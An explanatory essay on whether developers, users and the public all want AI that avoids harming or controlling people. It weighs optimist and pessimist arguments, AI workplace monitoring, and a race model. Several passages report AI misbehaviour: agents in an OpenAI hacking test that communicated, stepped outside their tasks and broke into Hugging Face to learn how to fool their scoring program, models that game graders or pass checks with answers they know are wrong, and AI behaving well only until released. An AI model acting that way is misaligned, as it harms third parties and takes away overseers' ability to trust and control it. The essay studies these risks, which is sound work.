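# Do developers, users and the public all want AI that avoids controlling or harming people?

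## What it means to say that everyone wants harmless AI

The convergence claim is that developers, users and the public broadly share a preference for AI that avoids controlling or harming people. Writers on AI risk disagree about whether this is true and, if it is, how reassuring it should be. They disagree partly because "everyone wants harmless AI" can mean several things, some much easier to believe than others.

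Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended a version of the claim about governments. Jin and Qian (2025), in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, quote him as saying that "people cooperate when interests are aligned". He argued that all countries want to prevent an AI takeover, so a country that found a way to do it would gladly tell the others. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a podcast episode from a few days earlier, Hinton also said that Britain, the US, Russia, China and Israel were all developing autonomous lethal weapons and that nothing would stop them. These views are consistent, because a government can fear an AI takeover and still pay for AI weapons that kill enemy soldiers.

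### Developers, users and the public

Developers are the companies and researchers who build an AI system. Users are the people and organisations who give it instructions, including governments that deploy it. The public is everyone the system affects, including third parties, the people who neither built it nor gave it instructions.

One person can be a developer, a user and a third party on the same day. In April 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer on their own. According to iTnews' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, which carries a Reuters report, a staff AI researcher posted one of the memos in a channel for the team that builds Meta's models. An engineer on that team would develop AI for a living and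 use AI agents in her own job, since Meta urges staff to do so even where it slows them down. She would also be a third party to the tracking software, which other people wrote and ordered. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wanted agents to do most of the work while people direct and review them, and the company was planning to lay off a tenth of its workforce. She may well want different things from AI as an engineer than she does as an employee.

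### Misalignment and misuse

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from very capable AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) sort risks by who has the bad intent. Misuse is harm that the user intends, such as when a hacker gets an AI system to help attack a power grid. In misalignment, the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving answers it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. They treat honest mistakes as a separate category, and also harms that arise from interactions among many parties when no single one is at fault. They warn that real cases will often mix these kinds.

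Their definition of misuse covers only uses that go against the developer's wishes. If a company built a tool for controlling people and sold it to a customer who wanted to control people, the customer's use of it would not count as misuse. Whether developers want harmless AI is in dispute, so the definition should not assume an answer. This report therefore uses "misuse" to mean any case in which a person deliberately uses AI to harm or control others, whether or not the developer minds. It uses "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues aims that neither its developers nor its users intended.

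The claim that everyone wants harmless AI is stronger for misalignment than for misuse. A misaligned system does something that none of the people in charge of it asked for, so they have much the same reason to object as everyone else. Misuse starts with someone who wants the AI to do something harmful, so agreement against it can't be complete while any misuse goes on. A defender of the claim can only argue that the dissenters are few or weak.

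Preventing misalignment can also make misuse worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider a future AI that is much better than humans at every kind of intellectual work. If its aims differ from its makers' aims, it has a reason to seize power, because power helps with almost any aim. If it faithfully serves its operators, thoughtless or malicious operators could use it to set up a dictatorship, which they could not do with a system that ignored them. They think this tradeoff depends on the alignment technique, and that some techniques need not raise the risk of misuse. Still, nearly everyone can want AI that obeys the people in charge of it and disagree entirely about what those people should tell it to do.

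Richard Ngo would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, based on research at OpenAI, he observed that once AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something on its own. From then on the episode looks much like misalignment, and the same monitoring would catch both. He preferred to speak of coalitions of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge. This is a good point about prevention, but a question about what people want depends heavily on whether a person gave the order.

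### Three readings of the claim

The convergence claim has at least three readings:

- (a) People do not want AI to harm or control them.
- (b) People do not want AI to harm or control anyone.
- (c) People will give up money, speed or convenience to prevent it.

Reading (a) is close to a truism. If everyone on Earth holds it, every harmful use of AI has at least one opponent, the victim. But the person giving the instruction may still favor that use, so (a) does not imply (b).

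The psychologist Geoffrey Miller's *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) centers on cases of this kind. In one, an AI gives tactical advice to a US platoon on a battlefield with a few hundred enemy soldiers and a few thousand civilians. Presumably none of these people wants the AI to get them killed, but the platoon may want its help in killing the enemy. One commenter replied that nobody wants an AI that tortures everyone to death, and Miller largely agreed, with exceptions such as eco-extremists who advocate human extinction. But "everyone" includes the person speaking, so (a) already rules out such an AI, and agreement about it is no evidence for (b). Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung even think it plausible that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, though they mention this only in passing.

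The step from (b) to (c) fails because people want other things as well. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) imagines Bob, a business owner who can buy an AI system that plans business strategy. His business thrives if he has the system and struggles if he doesn't. Bob suspects that if companies keep buying such systems, AI will control everything within several hundred years. Grace writes that he probably buys it without hesitating, much as businesses run petrol vehicles even when people in those businesses expect climate change to be a catastrophe.

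Grace argued that the outcome is partly misuse, partly misalignment and partly an accident by whoever left the decision to Bob. Bob's case also poses a problem for the convergence claim on AI takeover, where the claim looks safest. He may not want AI to take over, but he wants a good business more than he wants to prevent a takeover that he will not live to see.

### The vendor, the employer and the staff

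An employer might buy AI software to monitor its staff. Electronic monitoring is already common at work. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 69% of US workers reported electronic monitoring at work and 37% reported monitoring of their productivity.

On reading (a), the vendor, the employer and the staff all agree, because each wants not to be harmed by the software. The vendor and the employer have little to fear from it, and the sale goes ahead without needing the staff's approval. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI to monitor and evaluate workers* (2023) found that most US adults opposed several kinds of AI tracking at work. Construction Dive reports that 61% opposed tracking workers' movements and 70% opposed analysing their facial expressions. Pew also found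 that paid workers and younger adults were particularly likely to object. Staff have reasons beyond dignity to object, since Equitable Growth links continuous productivity monitoring, when combined with performance targets, to more mental distress and more physical injuries.

Under reading (b), the three begin to address different concerns. The vendor will deny wanting to harm anyone. In ITPro's *Big Brother is watching*, an executive of the software company TeamViewer says that monitoring tools "get a bad rap", that the most useful ones find the slow applications and faulty devices that waste employees' time, and that nobody should use them to track productivity. Employers are split. ITPro cites a 2025 survey by the Chartered Management Institute in which 53% of managers supported monitoring employees and 42% opposed it. Supporters could argue that monitoring catches inappropriate behaviour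 or misuse of working time, while 79% of the opponents said it undermines trust.

Probably every one of these managers would say they do not want software to harm their staff. It is harder for them to say they do not want it to control their staff, because directing people is a large part of what managers do, and any job involves some direction. So the vendor, the employer and the staff could all sign a statement of (b) and mean different things by it. The employer may see a record of every keystroke as ordinary supervision, while a clerk may see it as exactly the kind of control the statement was supposed to rule out.

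A survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, provides rough evidence against (c). It asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. About 60% said that such tools improved their decisions. Nearly two-thirds of the managers using them also reported at least one problem, and 27% saw inadequate protection of workers' physical or mental health, yet their firms still use the tools. The evidence is only rough because the category includes plain scheduling software and a mid-level manager may have no power to switch anything off. Among firms without such tools, high cost was the leading reason in every country. In five of the six, staff resistance came second and concern for workers third, so some employers do forgo the software for their workers' sake.

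Weeks of protest by Meta's staff won only limited concessions on the recording of their work laptops. The top-rated comment under the announcement was a question about how to opt out, and Bosworth answered that nobody could on a work laptop, according to Entrepreneur's *'This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable'*. More than 1,500 workers signed a petition. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. The company paused the whole programme later in June, but only after it had let the entire company see sensitive data, according to *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026). Meta said it used the data only to train models and never to assess performance, which makes the programme milder in purpose than software that scores people.

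Suppose instead that the monitoring software becomes an agent with access to the company's systems. It evades oversight, locks out the employer's administrators, blocks the vendor's updates and starts directing the staff towards goals that no human chose. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* similarly describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control. The vendor has lost control of its product, the employer has lost control of its company, and the staff are managed by a system that nobody can remove. All of them object, and they can do so purely from self-interest, because (a) is enough. They need not care about one another or agree on what counts as fair supervision.

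Reading (c) is still possible even in this case. The employer weighs a saving this year against a takeover that may never happen, which is Bob's position with a shorter time horizon. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, has the same worry about AI developers, because a furious race to build powerful systems could leave everyone worse off.

### What people say and what they choose

A stated preference is what people say they want, for example in a survey, while a revealed preference is what their choices show they want when they have to give something up to get it. Surveys can provide a good deal of evidence about (a) and (b). Reading (c) is about what people will give up, so it needs evidence from choices where they did so.

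The main weakness of survey answers is that respondents give up nothing by giving them. In the Pew survey, 66% of US adults said they would not apply to an employer that gave AI a significant part in choosing whom to hire, UPI (2023) reported. Nobody had to turn down a job to say so, and 61% had heard nothing at all about employers using AI to hire. Some of the 66% would surely have kept their word, but the survey didn't measure how many.

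People give something up when they make a choice, but their choices reflect more than their preferences. Some workers don't know they are being monitored. In a poll by the AFL-CIO, the US union federation, 94% said that workers should know if AI is monitoring their work, but only 7% of people in work said that their employer had disclosed how or when it does so. (The federation campaigns on the issue, so its poll should be read with some caution.) A worker who doesn't know about the software does not consent to it by coming to work. Others may get used to monitoring. The psychologist Cornelius König, in Nautilus' *Your Boss Is Watching You*, says that workers may briefly work harder under monitoring but then get used to it and return to their routines, so an absence of complaints after a year could reflect acceptance or just habit. People also often lack alternatives. Meta's staff could not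 at first opt out of monitoring on their work laptops, and a worker who resigns over monitoring may find it at the next employer too, because it is so common.

Employers' choices are also hard to interpret. König reviewed the research and found little evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, yet companies keep buying it. Nautilus expects the market to exceed $4 billion in 2026. An employer who believes that monitoring raises output may have no desire for control and just be wrong about the product. We can infer what people want from their purchases only if we also know what they believe.

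The most informative choices are therefore those of people who knew what they were choosing, had a real alternative and gave something up for their choice. Such choices are rare. The Meta petition partly meets these conditions, because signing a complaint at a company that is planning layoffs is riskier than answering a poll.

There are four main positions on the claim that developers, users and the public all want AI that avoids controlling or harming people. The first is that the claim is true. The second is that agreement does not make AI safe. The third is that people want AI to control or harm others. The fourth is that a small malicious minority is enough to cause harm.

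## The case that developers, users and the public want the same thing

Some people believe that developers, users and the public want the same thing, and find this reassuring. They argue that a disaster would hurt the people who build AI along with everyone else, and that a company makes more money from a product that doesn't harm its customers. This argument doesn't depend on AI companies being unusually virtuous.

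### A disaster would hit the developers too

In August 2019 Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, told AI Impacts that he expected AI developers to be careful because human extinction would kill them too (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). Shah was later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan.

Shah's interviewers asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought that people who expect this are wrong to compare AI to nuclear weapons, as they often do. A government can want nuclear missiles because the threat of using them deters its enemies, and the missiles do no damage at home unless an enemy fires back. It has no reason to want a misaligned AI that causes extinction, because that AI would kill its own developers without any retaliation.

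There is no advantage in being first to build an AI that kills everyone, whereas there was one in being first to build nuclear weapons. Nuclear war is also suicidal for whoever starts it, and countries built the weapons anyway, but in 1945 only the US had the bomb, so it could use it without fear of a nuclear reply. A better nuclear comparison is probably an accident such as Chernobyl, which nobody at the plant or in the Soviet government wanted. Shah therefore seems right about the motives, but not wanting a disaster did not prevent one at Chernobyl.

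Shah gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against us, even if longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future) did nothing more about it. For this estimate, he imagined that the AI safety field vanished but its past work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. He had not adjusted the figure for what other researchers believed, and he said it felt overconfident. It excluded misuse, as well as a scenario he thought could still happen, in which people gradually hand the economy over to AI until they have no say in it.

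The developers' wish to survive was only a small part of Shah's case for 90%. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually, so that systems would fail in minor ways before they failed in catastrophic ones, and researchers would fix the underlying problem each time. He gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed after someone noticed that AI systems treated groups of people unfairly. If AI instead went from below human level to far above it within a week, he guessed that the chance of doom would be 70%, though he held that number loosely. Developers would want to live just as much in that case, but they would have no time to do anything about the danger.

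Other optimists of the period also relied on progress being gradual. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarises AI Impacts' conversations with Shah and four other researchers who were relatively hopeful about AI safety. All five seemed to expect progress without sudden jumps.

Developers who all want to avoid extinction may still disagree about taking precautions, because they disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a company's leaders consider extinction a thousand times as bad as a year's delay. A year's delay is worth it to them only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points. Leaders who put the total risk at 10% might well wait, but those who find the idea ridiculous will not. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a commentator who applies similar reasoning to rivals, arguing that unless a developer thinks doom is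 much more likely than not, it has to worry that another team will align its AI well enough and win. Even leaders who estimate the risk correctly may count only their own losses, although almost everyone who would die is outside their company.

### Shah's position in 2026

Shah now leads the work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can.) He spoke for himself, not for Google, in an interview that the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in December 2025 and released in June 2026. He still thinks catastrophic misalignment probably won't happen, but his main reasons have little to do with what anybody wants.

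One reason is that Shah has found no compelling argument that misalignment happens by default. People often argue that developers will accidentally train AI to deceive them by rewarding answers that only look good. Shah agrees that this could easily happen. But he expects companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, so his default prediction is a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of the week. A model would need much longer-term goals to try to take over the world. He can't rule out that short-term cheating would grow into such goals, and he thinks the possibility justifies significant effort, including his own career.

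He also still expects people to foresee many of the problems and act on them. But he grants that once AI becomes able to take over, safety methods developed earlier will have to keep working, even if the AI has been behaving well only because it was waiting for that chance. The good behaviour of the models of late 2025 did not reassure him much. His original worry was the difficulty of overseeing AI that reasons in ways people struggle to follow, and those models did not yet pose that problem.

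The 90% may no longer be Shah's estimate. In Wiblin and Harris's *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (2023), he said that putting the chance of misalignment going badly anywhere from 1% to 50% seemed justifiable, and that his earlier figures had been consistent mainly because he kept repeating them.

Shah's description of AI companies in the 2026 interview also fits poorly with the idea that fear of extinction makes them careful. He said that they do care, but that outsiders would do better to think of them as apathetic. The reason, according to the write-up by Wiblin, who hosted the interview, is that a model such as Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from fast responses to speaking many languages, and a safety change can spoil any of the others. So the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time.

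Shared interests still matter to his view in one way. When a listener asked why he did not work on slowing AI down, he answered that by far the biggest obstacle to a global pause is that people don't agree that AI is going to take over. Good evidence either way would help settle that disagreement. I think the best case for optimism is that two groups can resolve a dispute by finding out who is right if they want the same thing and disagree about the facts, but not if they want different things.

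### Why a company would pay for safety

Developers have a commercial reason to avoid harming people, even if no one fears extinction. A hospital might pay for an AI system to write letters for patients going home, and the system might sometimes invent a drug dose. When the hospital finds out, it cancels the contract, and other hospitals hear about it. An injured patient sues. If errors like this keep happening, a regulator makes every vendor prove its system's accuracy before selling it, which is expensive. A vendor that expects all this will fix the doses before the first sale, even if it doesn't care about patients.

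The vendor's decision comes down to a simple inequality. Let C be the cost of the fix. Let H be what the vendor loses in contracts, damages and new regulation if people discover the harm and connect it to the product, and let t be the chance that they do. The fix pays for itself when

C < t × H.

If the fix costs £2 million and a scandal would cost £50 million, the vendor gains by fixing the system whenever the chance of a scandal is above 4%.

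With AI, removing harm can also be part of making the product work. Shah told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that something like alignment work had become the bottleneck to releasing useful products. The models had the abilities, but companies were unsure whether they could get the models to use them as intended. A customer who asks for a working program and gets one that only appears to work has much the same complaint as a safety researcher. Shah also mentioned that planes don't crash, as a sign that societies sometimes coordinate to avoid risks. He had made that point in a comment written in under an hour, and he did not think it should change anyone's views very much.

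The commercial argument is attractive because it hardly depends on reading (c), the willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If safety attracts customers, the company ends up sacrificing nothing to provide it.

### Ordinary training and ordinary markets

People often call the optimistic view "alignment by default", but they use the phrase for two different claims. The first is that ordinary training methods are enough to make AI do what its developers want. The second is that ordinary market incentives are enough, because companies competing for customers will find and pay for whatever alignment requires. Only the second claim depends on what people want from AI, since the first is about technology and could be true even if every developer wanted to use AI to control people.

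*AI Alignment is the Default*, by the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, replies to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of ability and use it to research alignment before going further. Decker sees no deep difference between training an AI to write code that solves a problem and training it not to kill all humans, so he regards an aligned AI as simply a capable one. He expects engineers to patch problems as they appear, just as regulators require engine inspections after metal fatigue brings down a plane. A reader objected in the comments that when developers train a model to behave well, they can't tell whether they have changed its goals or taught it what behaviour they expect. This seems to me the central difficulty, and the comparison with aircraft doesn't address it, because an engine doesn't behave differently when it is being inspected, as a model might.

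Decker offers little support for the claim about markets. He thinks only a company with market power can afford to delay a release while it fixes problems, so he prefers a monopoly to a slowdown that lets riskier companies catch up. He fears obedient AI, and expects that if AI destroys or enslaves us, humans will have told it to. That fear fits his optimism about training and reflects the tradeoff that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung described.

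Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, came closer to an argument from preferences. Fortune (2023) reported his remarks at a press event in Paris, where he called the idea of AI as a grave threat "preposterously ridiculous". If you realise that an AI system isn't safe, he said, "you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. LeCun is surely right that few developers would knowingly build an AI that would kill them. But he also assumes that they would realise the danger in time, and wanting to avoid it doesn't guarantee that they would.

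LeCun has since kept to his position. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun, by then executive chairman of AMI Labs, tells people to ignore the CEOs of AI companies, who in his view gain from "propping up the power" of what they sell, by which he means exaggerating how dangerous their models are. But if commercial interest can lead a CEO to exaggerate danger, it could also lead one to play down a flaw that would put customers off.

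The psychologist Steven Pinker argues from how engineers work. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he ridiculed the idea that people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI would be stupid enough to give it control of the world without testing it. He saw AI as a technology like any other, which engineers develop bit by bit, design to meet many conditions at once, test before use and keep adjusting for safety. But according to Shah, having to meet those many conditions is what makes safety improvements so hard to get into Gemini, which is a slight problem for Pinker's argument.

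Adam Gleave, another of the researchers in Bergal's summary, doubted that AI researchers had these habits. He thought the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results, and he did not expect it to put much effort into reliability without strong external or commercial pressure. Self-driving cars were a partial exception, with a reasonably good safety record, and he noted that their risks are very obvious. Commercial pressure has grown enormously since he said this in 2019, so his remark now partly supports the market argument.

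### Agreement for different reasons

The position also has a moral version that does not depend on self-interest. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how people with incompatible religions and philosophies could live under the same basic rules. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which each group endorses the rules for its own reasons. A Christian might support freedom of conscience because they think God does not value forced belief, and an atheist might support it because they think people should run their own lives.

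Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that we can decide which values AI should follow without first discovering the true morality. We need fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. Human rights are one candidate, because people have found support for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. A rule against AI that kills or enslaves people could win support in the same way. A utilitarian would back it because it prevents suffering, a Kantian because enslaving people treats them as mere tools, and many religious believers because they hold human life sacred.

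Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it lacks the strength to win. His example of such a truce was the toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when either side would have imposed its faith if it had become dominant. Agreement based on a shared fear of an AI takeover looks more like a *modus vivendi*. Two hostile governments could both support limits on AI outside anyone's control, but either might drop every limit on AI that obeys its own orders once it had a clear lead.

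A real overlapping consensus would be much better news, because the people in it would object to the harm itself, whoever suffers it. Gabriel's argument makes it plausible that people could reach one, and surveys can partly show whether they have. Even then, they might agree only on general principles. The employer and the clerk who disagree about keystroke recording could both sincerely endorse a right to liberty. Rawls also counted only reasonable views, so the consensus would exclude a person who simply wants to dominate others.

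### Visible, early and traceable failures

Shah's 2019 argument is good evidence for reading (a), that people don't want AI to harm or control *them*, and it applies to the people who run AI companies. The commercial argument also starts from (a), since customers leave when a product hurts them. It only indirectly supports (b), that people don't want AI to harm anyone. Staff whose employer monitors them with AI aren't the vendor's customers, so they can't cancel the contract and have to rely on courts, regulators or unions to make the vendor care. Only Gabriel's argument addresses (b) directly. None of these arguments establishes (c), and the commercial argument works without (c) only as long as safety is profitable.

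Whether safety is profitable depends on what happens after something goes wrong. The vendor in the hospital example fixes the doses because it expects someone to notice the errors while there are still few of them, and to know which system wrote the letter.

Buyers can't punish a company for harm they don't know about. If the chance of discovery in that example falls from 10% to 2%, the expected cost of a scandal falls from £5 million to £1 million, and the £2 million fix costs more than it would save. Misaligned AI could be especially hard to detect. An AI whose wrong answers pass human checking, as in the DeepMind plan's example, might get excellent reviews. Similarly, Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. Buyers had little reason to complain until outside researchers measured the exhaust on the road.

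Some of what Shah recommends would make failures easier to see. He told 80,000 Hours that he wants outside auditors with real access to AI companies, partly because they would not share the biases of people who work there. He also likes AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by one person that rates how well companies guard against catastrophes. He thinks companies might compete to advertise themselves as the safest if they came to accept a scorecard like it, but he was not sure that AI Lab Watch was useful yet.

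Lawsuits and lost contracts also come after the harm. With aircraft, the harm is terrible but society survives it. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, after which regulators grounded the plane, Boeing lost billions and engineers changed the design. After an AI takeover, there would be no court in which to sue. So lawsuits and lost contracts can push companies to prevent a takeover only if smaller, similar failures happen first. Shah told AI Impacts in 2019 that he would be very surprised if an AI deceived us into extinction without anyone having caught an earlier system deceiving people. He may well be right, but developers would also need enough time between the warning and the disaster to find a real fix.

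Paul Christiano, who was also one of the relative optimists of 2019, now thinks there is much less time. According to 80,000 Hours' description of his Hinton Lectures, he expects AI to improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as it automates AI research. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) quotes him as saying at the lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. If so, warning signs will be harder to see and will come closer to the disaster.

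The commercial incentive also depends on someone tracing the harm to the seller. If trading systems from fifty companies together crash a market, it may be impossible to say whose system was at fault. Even when the responsible company is obvious, one worth £1 billion can lose at most £1 billion, whether its AI does that much damage or a thousand times as much. So the incentive reflects a smaller share of the harm as the harm grows, and almost none of it in the case of extinction.

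Finally, customers have no influence over a system that a company never sells. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng about a proposed pause in AI development, LeCun favoured regulating products that reach the public and saw no point in regulating research and development. But Shah said in his 2026 interview that a misaligned model could more easily cause problems inside the company that built it, where it gets permissions it would never have outside. A company that uses its best model for its own research has no customer to lose if the model acts against the company's interests. It still has its own reasons to be careful, as Shah argued in 2019, but their strength depends on how likely its leaders think a disaster is.

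## The case that agreement does not make AI safe

Many people who worry about AI accept that developers, users and the public do not want it to harm or control them, but they think this agreement does little to ensure that AI will be safe. Developers may fail to build the safe AI that everyone wants, partly because they can't tell whether they have built it. Competition may also push each developer to take risks that all of them dislike.

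### Why people might deploy a misaligned AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) takes the optimists' argument seriously. If we couldn't build planes that stay in the air, he points out, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. Likewise, developers who can't stop their cleaning robots from killing the cat will struggle to sell them. So he doesn't expect anyone to deliberately release an AI that is already visibly out of control. He worries about an AI that does excellent work and passes its tests, but would still try to gain power over people in some situation the tests didn't cover.

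A developer deciding whether to release an AI has to judge how likely it is to be misaligned, and could easily get this wrong. Engineers make bridges safe partly by understanding the physics of each part. AI developers understand much less about why a trained system does what it does, so they rely more on testing. No set of tests covers everything an AI will meet, and an AI that wants to be released has a reason to behave well until it is. Carlsmith notes that parents can usually spot a young child's lies, but would find it much harder to spot those of an adult far cleverer than they are.

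People might even release an AI they suspect is dangerous. Carlsmith imagines that scientists engineer chimpanzees cleverer than any human and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimps solve problems in return for food and entertainment. The chimps don't care about helping people and would seize power if it got them more food. But they can design vaccines, cure cancer and plan election campaigns. When a pandemic breaks out, there is enormous pressure to let them design the vaccine, and a candidate who refuses their advice loses to one who takes it. Each use gives the chimps a little more influence, until some of them get a chance to take more than anyone meant to give them. Like Grace's Bob with his business-planning AI, the people using the chimps want what the chimps can give them, such as the vaccine, more than they want to be safe.

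Carlsmith accepts that an AI disaster would also harm the decision-makers, unlike climate change, where each emitter suffers only a little, and later. But a single release may add very little to the total risk, so a developer can go ahead without feeling reckless. And people have often risked their lives for glory, their country or a scientific discovery.

The number of developers also matters. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous system, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. (These figures are invented. Real developers use similar methods, so they would probably make similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that at least one fails but more likely that many fail together.)

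Carlsmith still did not think catastrophe was likely. In 2021 he estimated a roughly 5% chance that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2070, with catastrophic results, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a later step in the argument. He would not be surprised if AI agents were misaligned to some degree, but that could mean only that an AI cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He argues that a catastrophe requires an AI that cares so little about people that it would accept the disempowerment of all humanity to achieve its goals. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. He asked GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, whether it would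 infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

Thorstad is right that Carlsmith's argument about deployment isn't enough to show that AI would cause a catastrophe. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's question is weaker evidence, because an AI can know that something is wrong and do it anyway.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated and about 700 of these took part in the attack. METR evaluates AI systems and took no payment from OpenAI for the work.

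Some of the agents' tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that began looking for a way to fool the scoring program were mostly those with impossible tasks. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, rather than to steal the answers. They also wrongly believed that the program would check whether they had reached their answers as intended.

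No stakeholder asked for this attack. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill, and Hugging Face was a third party with no say in the test. METR also found that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. This counts against calling the episode an accident with a dangerous tool, even though OpenAI had told the agents to hack something. A model that answers ethical questions well, as GPT-4o did for Thorstad, might do the same.

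METR's account of the motive is a careful best guess. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

If METR is right, Thorstad and Shah can both take some comfort from the agents' motive. The agents were trying to pass a test and, as far as METR could tell, weren't seeking power over anyone. This is close to Shah's prediction of models that cheat to get a high score by the end of the week. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is more alarmed. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports his worry that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. His timing is a guess, but agents could do enormous damage while pursuing a good mark, even if they don't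 seek power for its own sake.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That partly confirms Shah's expectation that AI will fail in smaller ways first and that developers will respond. But OpenAI failed to prevent the break-in even though it had every reason to.

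### A model of the race

Competition could lead developers to take even risks they fully understand. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple model of how this could happen.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

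A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". A team with e = 0 doesn't mind whose AI works, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

They then look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. In the simplest version nobody knows how capable any team is, even their own. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because who wins matters only if the AI works. On the other hand, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

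s × e / µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ / (e × n).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of s = 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took full precautions. Both teams would therefore prefer a safe race, but neither can get one by being safe on its own. With five such teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving enmity to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams but only lowers it to 60% for five.

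More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when every team can see how capable the others are. The leader's level of safety then equals its lead over the second team divided by e (up to a maximum of 1), so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds. Real AI companies routinely compare their models on public tests, which is closer to this version than to the one where teams know nothing about capabilities.

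Among other simplifications, the model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that precautions always slow developers down. The commercial argument for safety was that a well-behaved AI is often a better product. Carlsmith, who takes racing seriously, points out that drug companies also gain from being first, yet this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety. He suggests that markets, regulators and courts may have kept minimum safety standards high enough. But drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell a drug, so the comparison is most reassuring for an AI industry with similar rules.

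### Two companies and one race

A smaller example shows how much depends on how the companies value losing. Two companies each choose whether to be careful or hurry. Each values winning at 100, losing at 40 and a disaster at 0. These numbers, and the probabilities below, are illustrative.

If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%. Each can expect

0.98 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 68.6.

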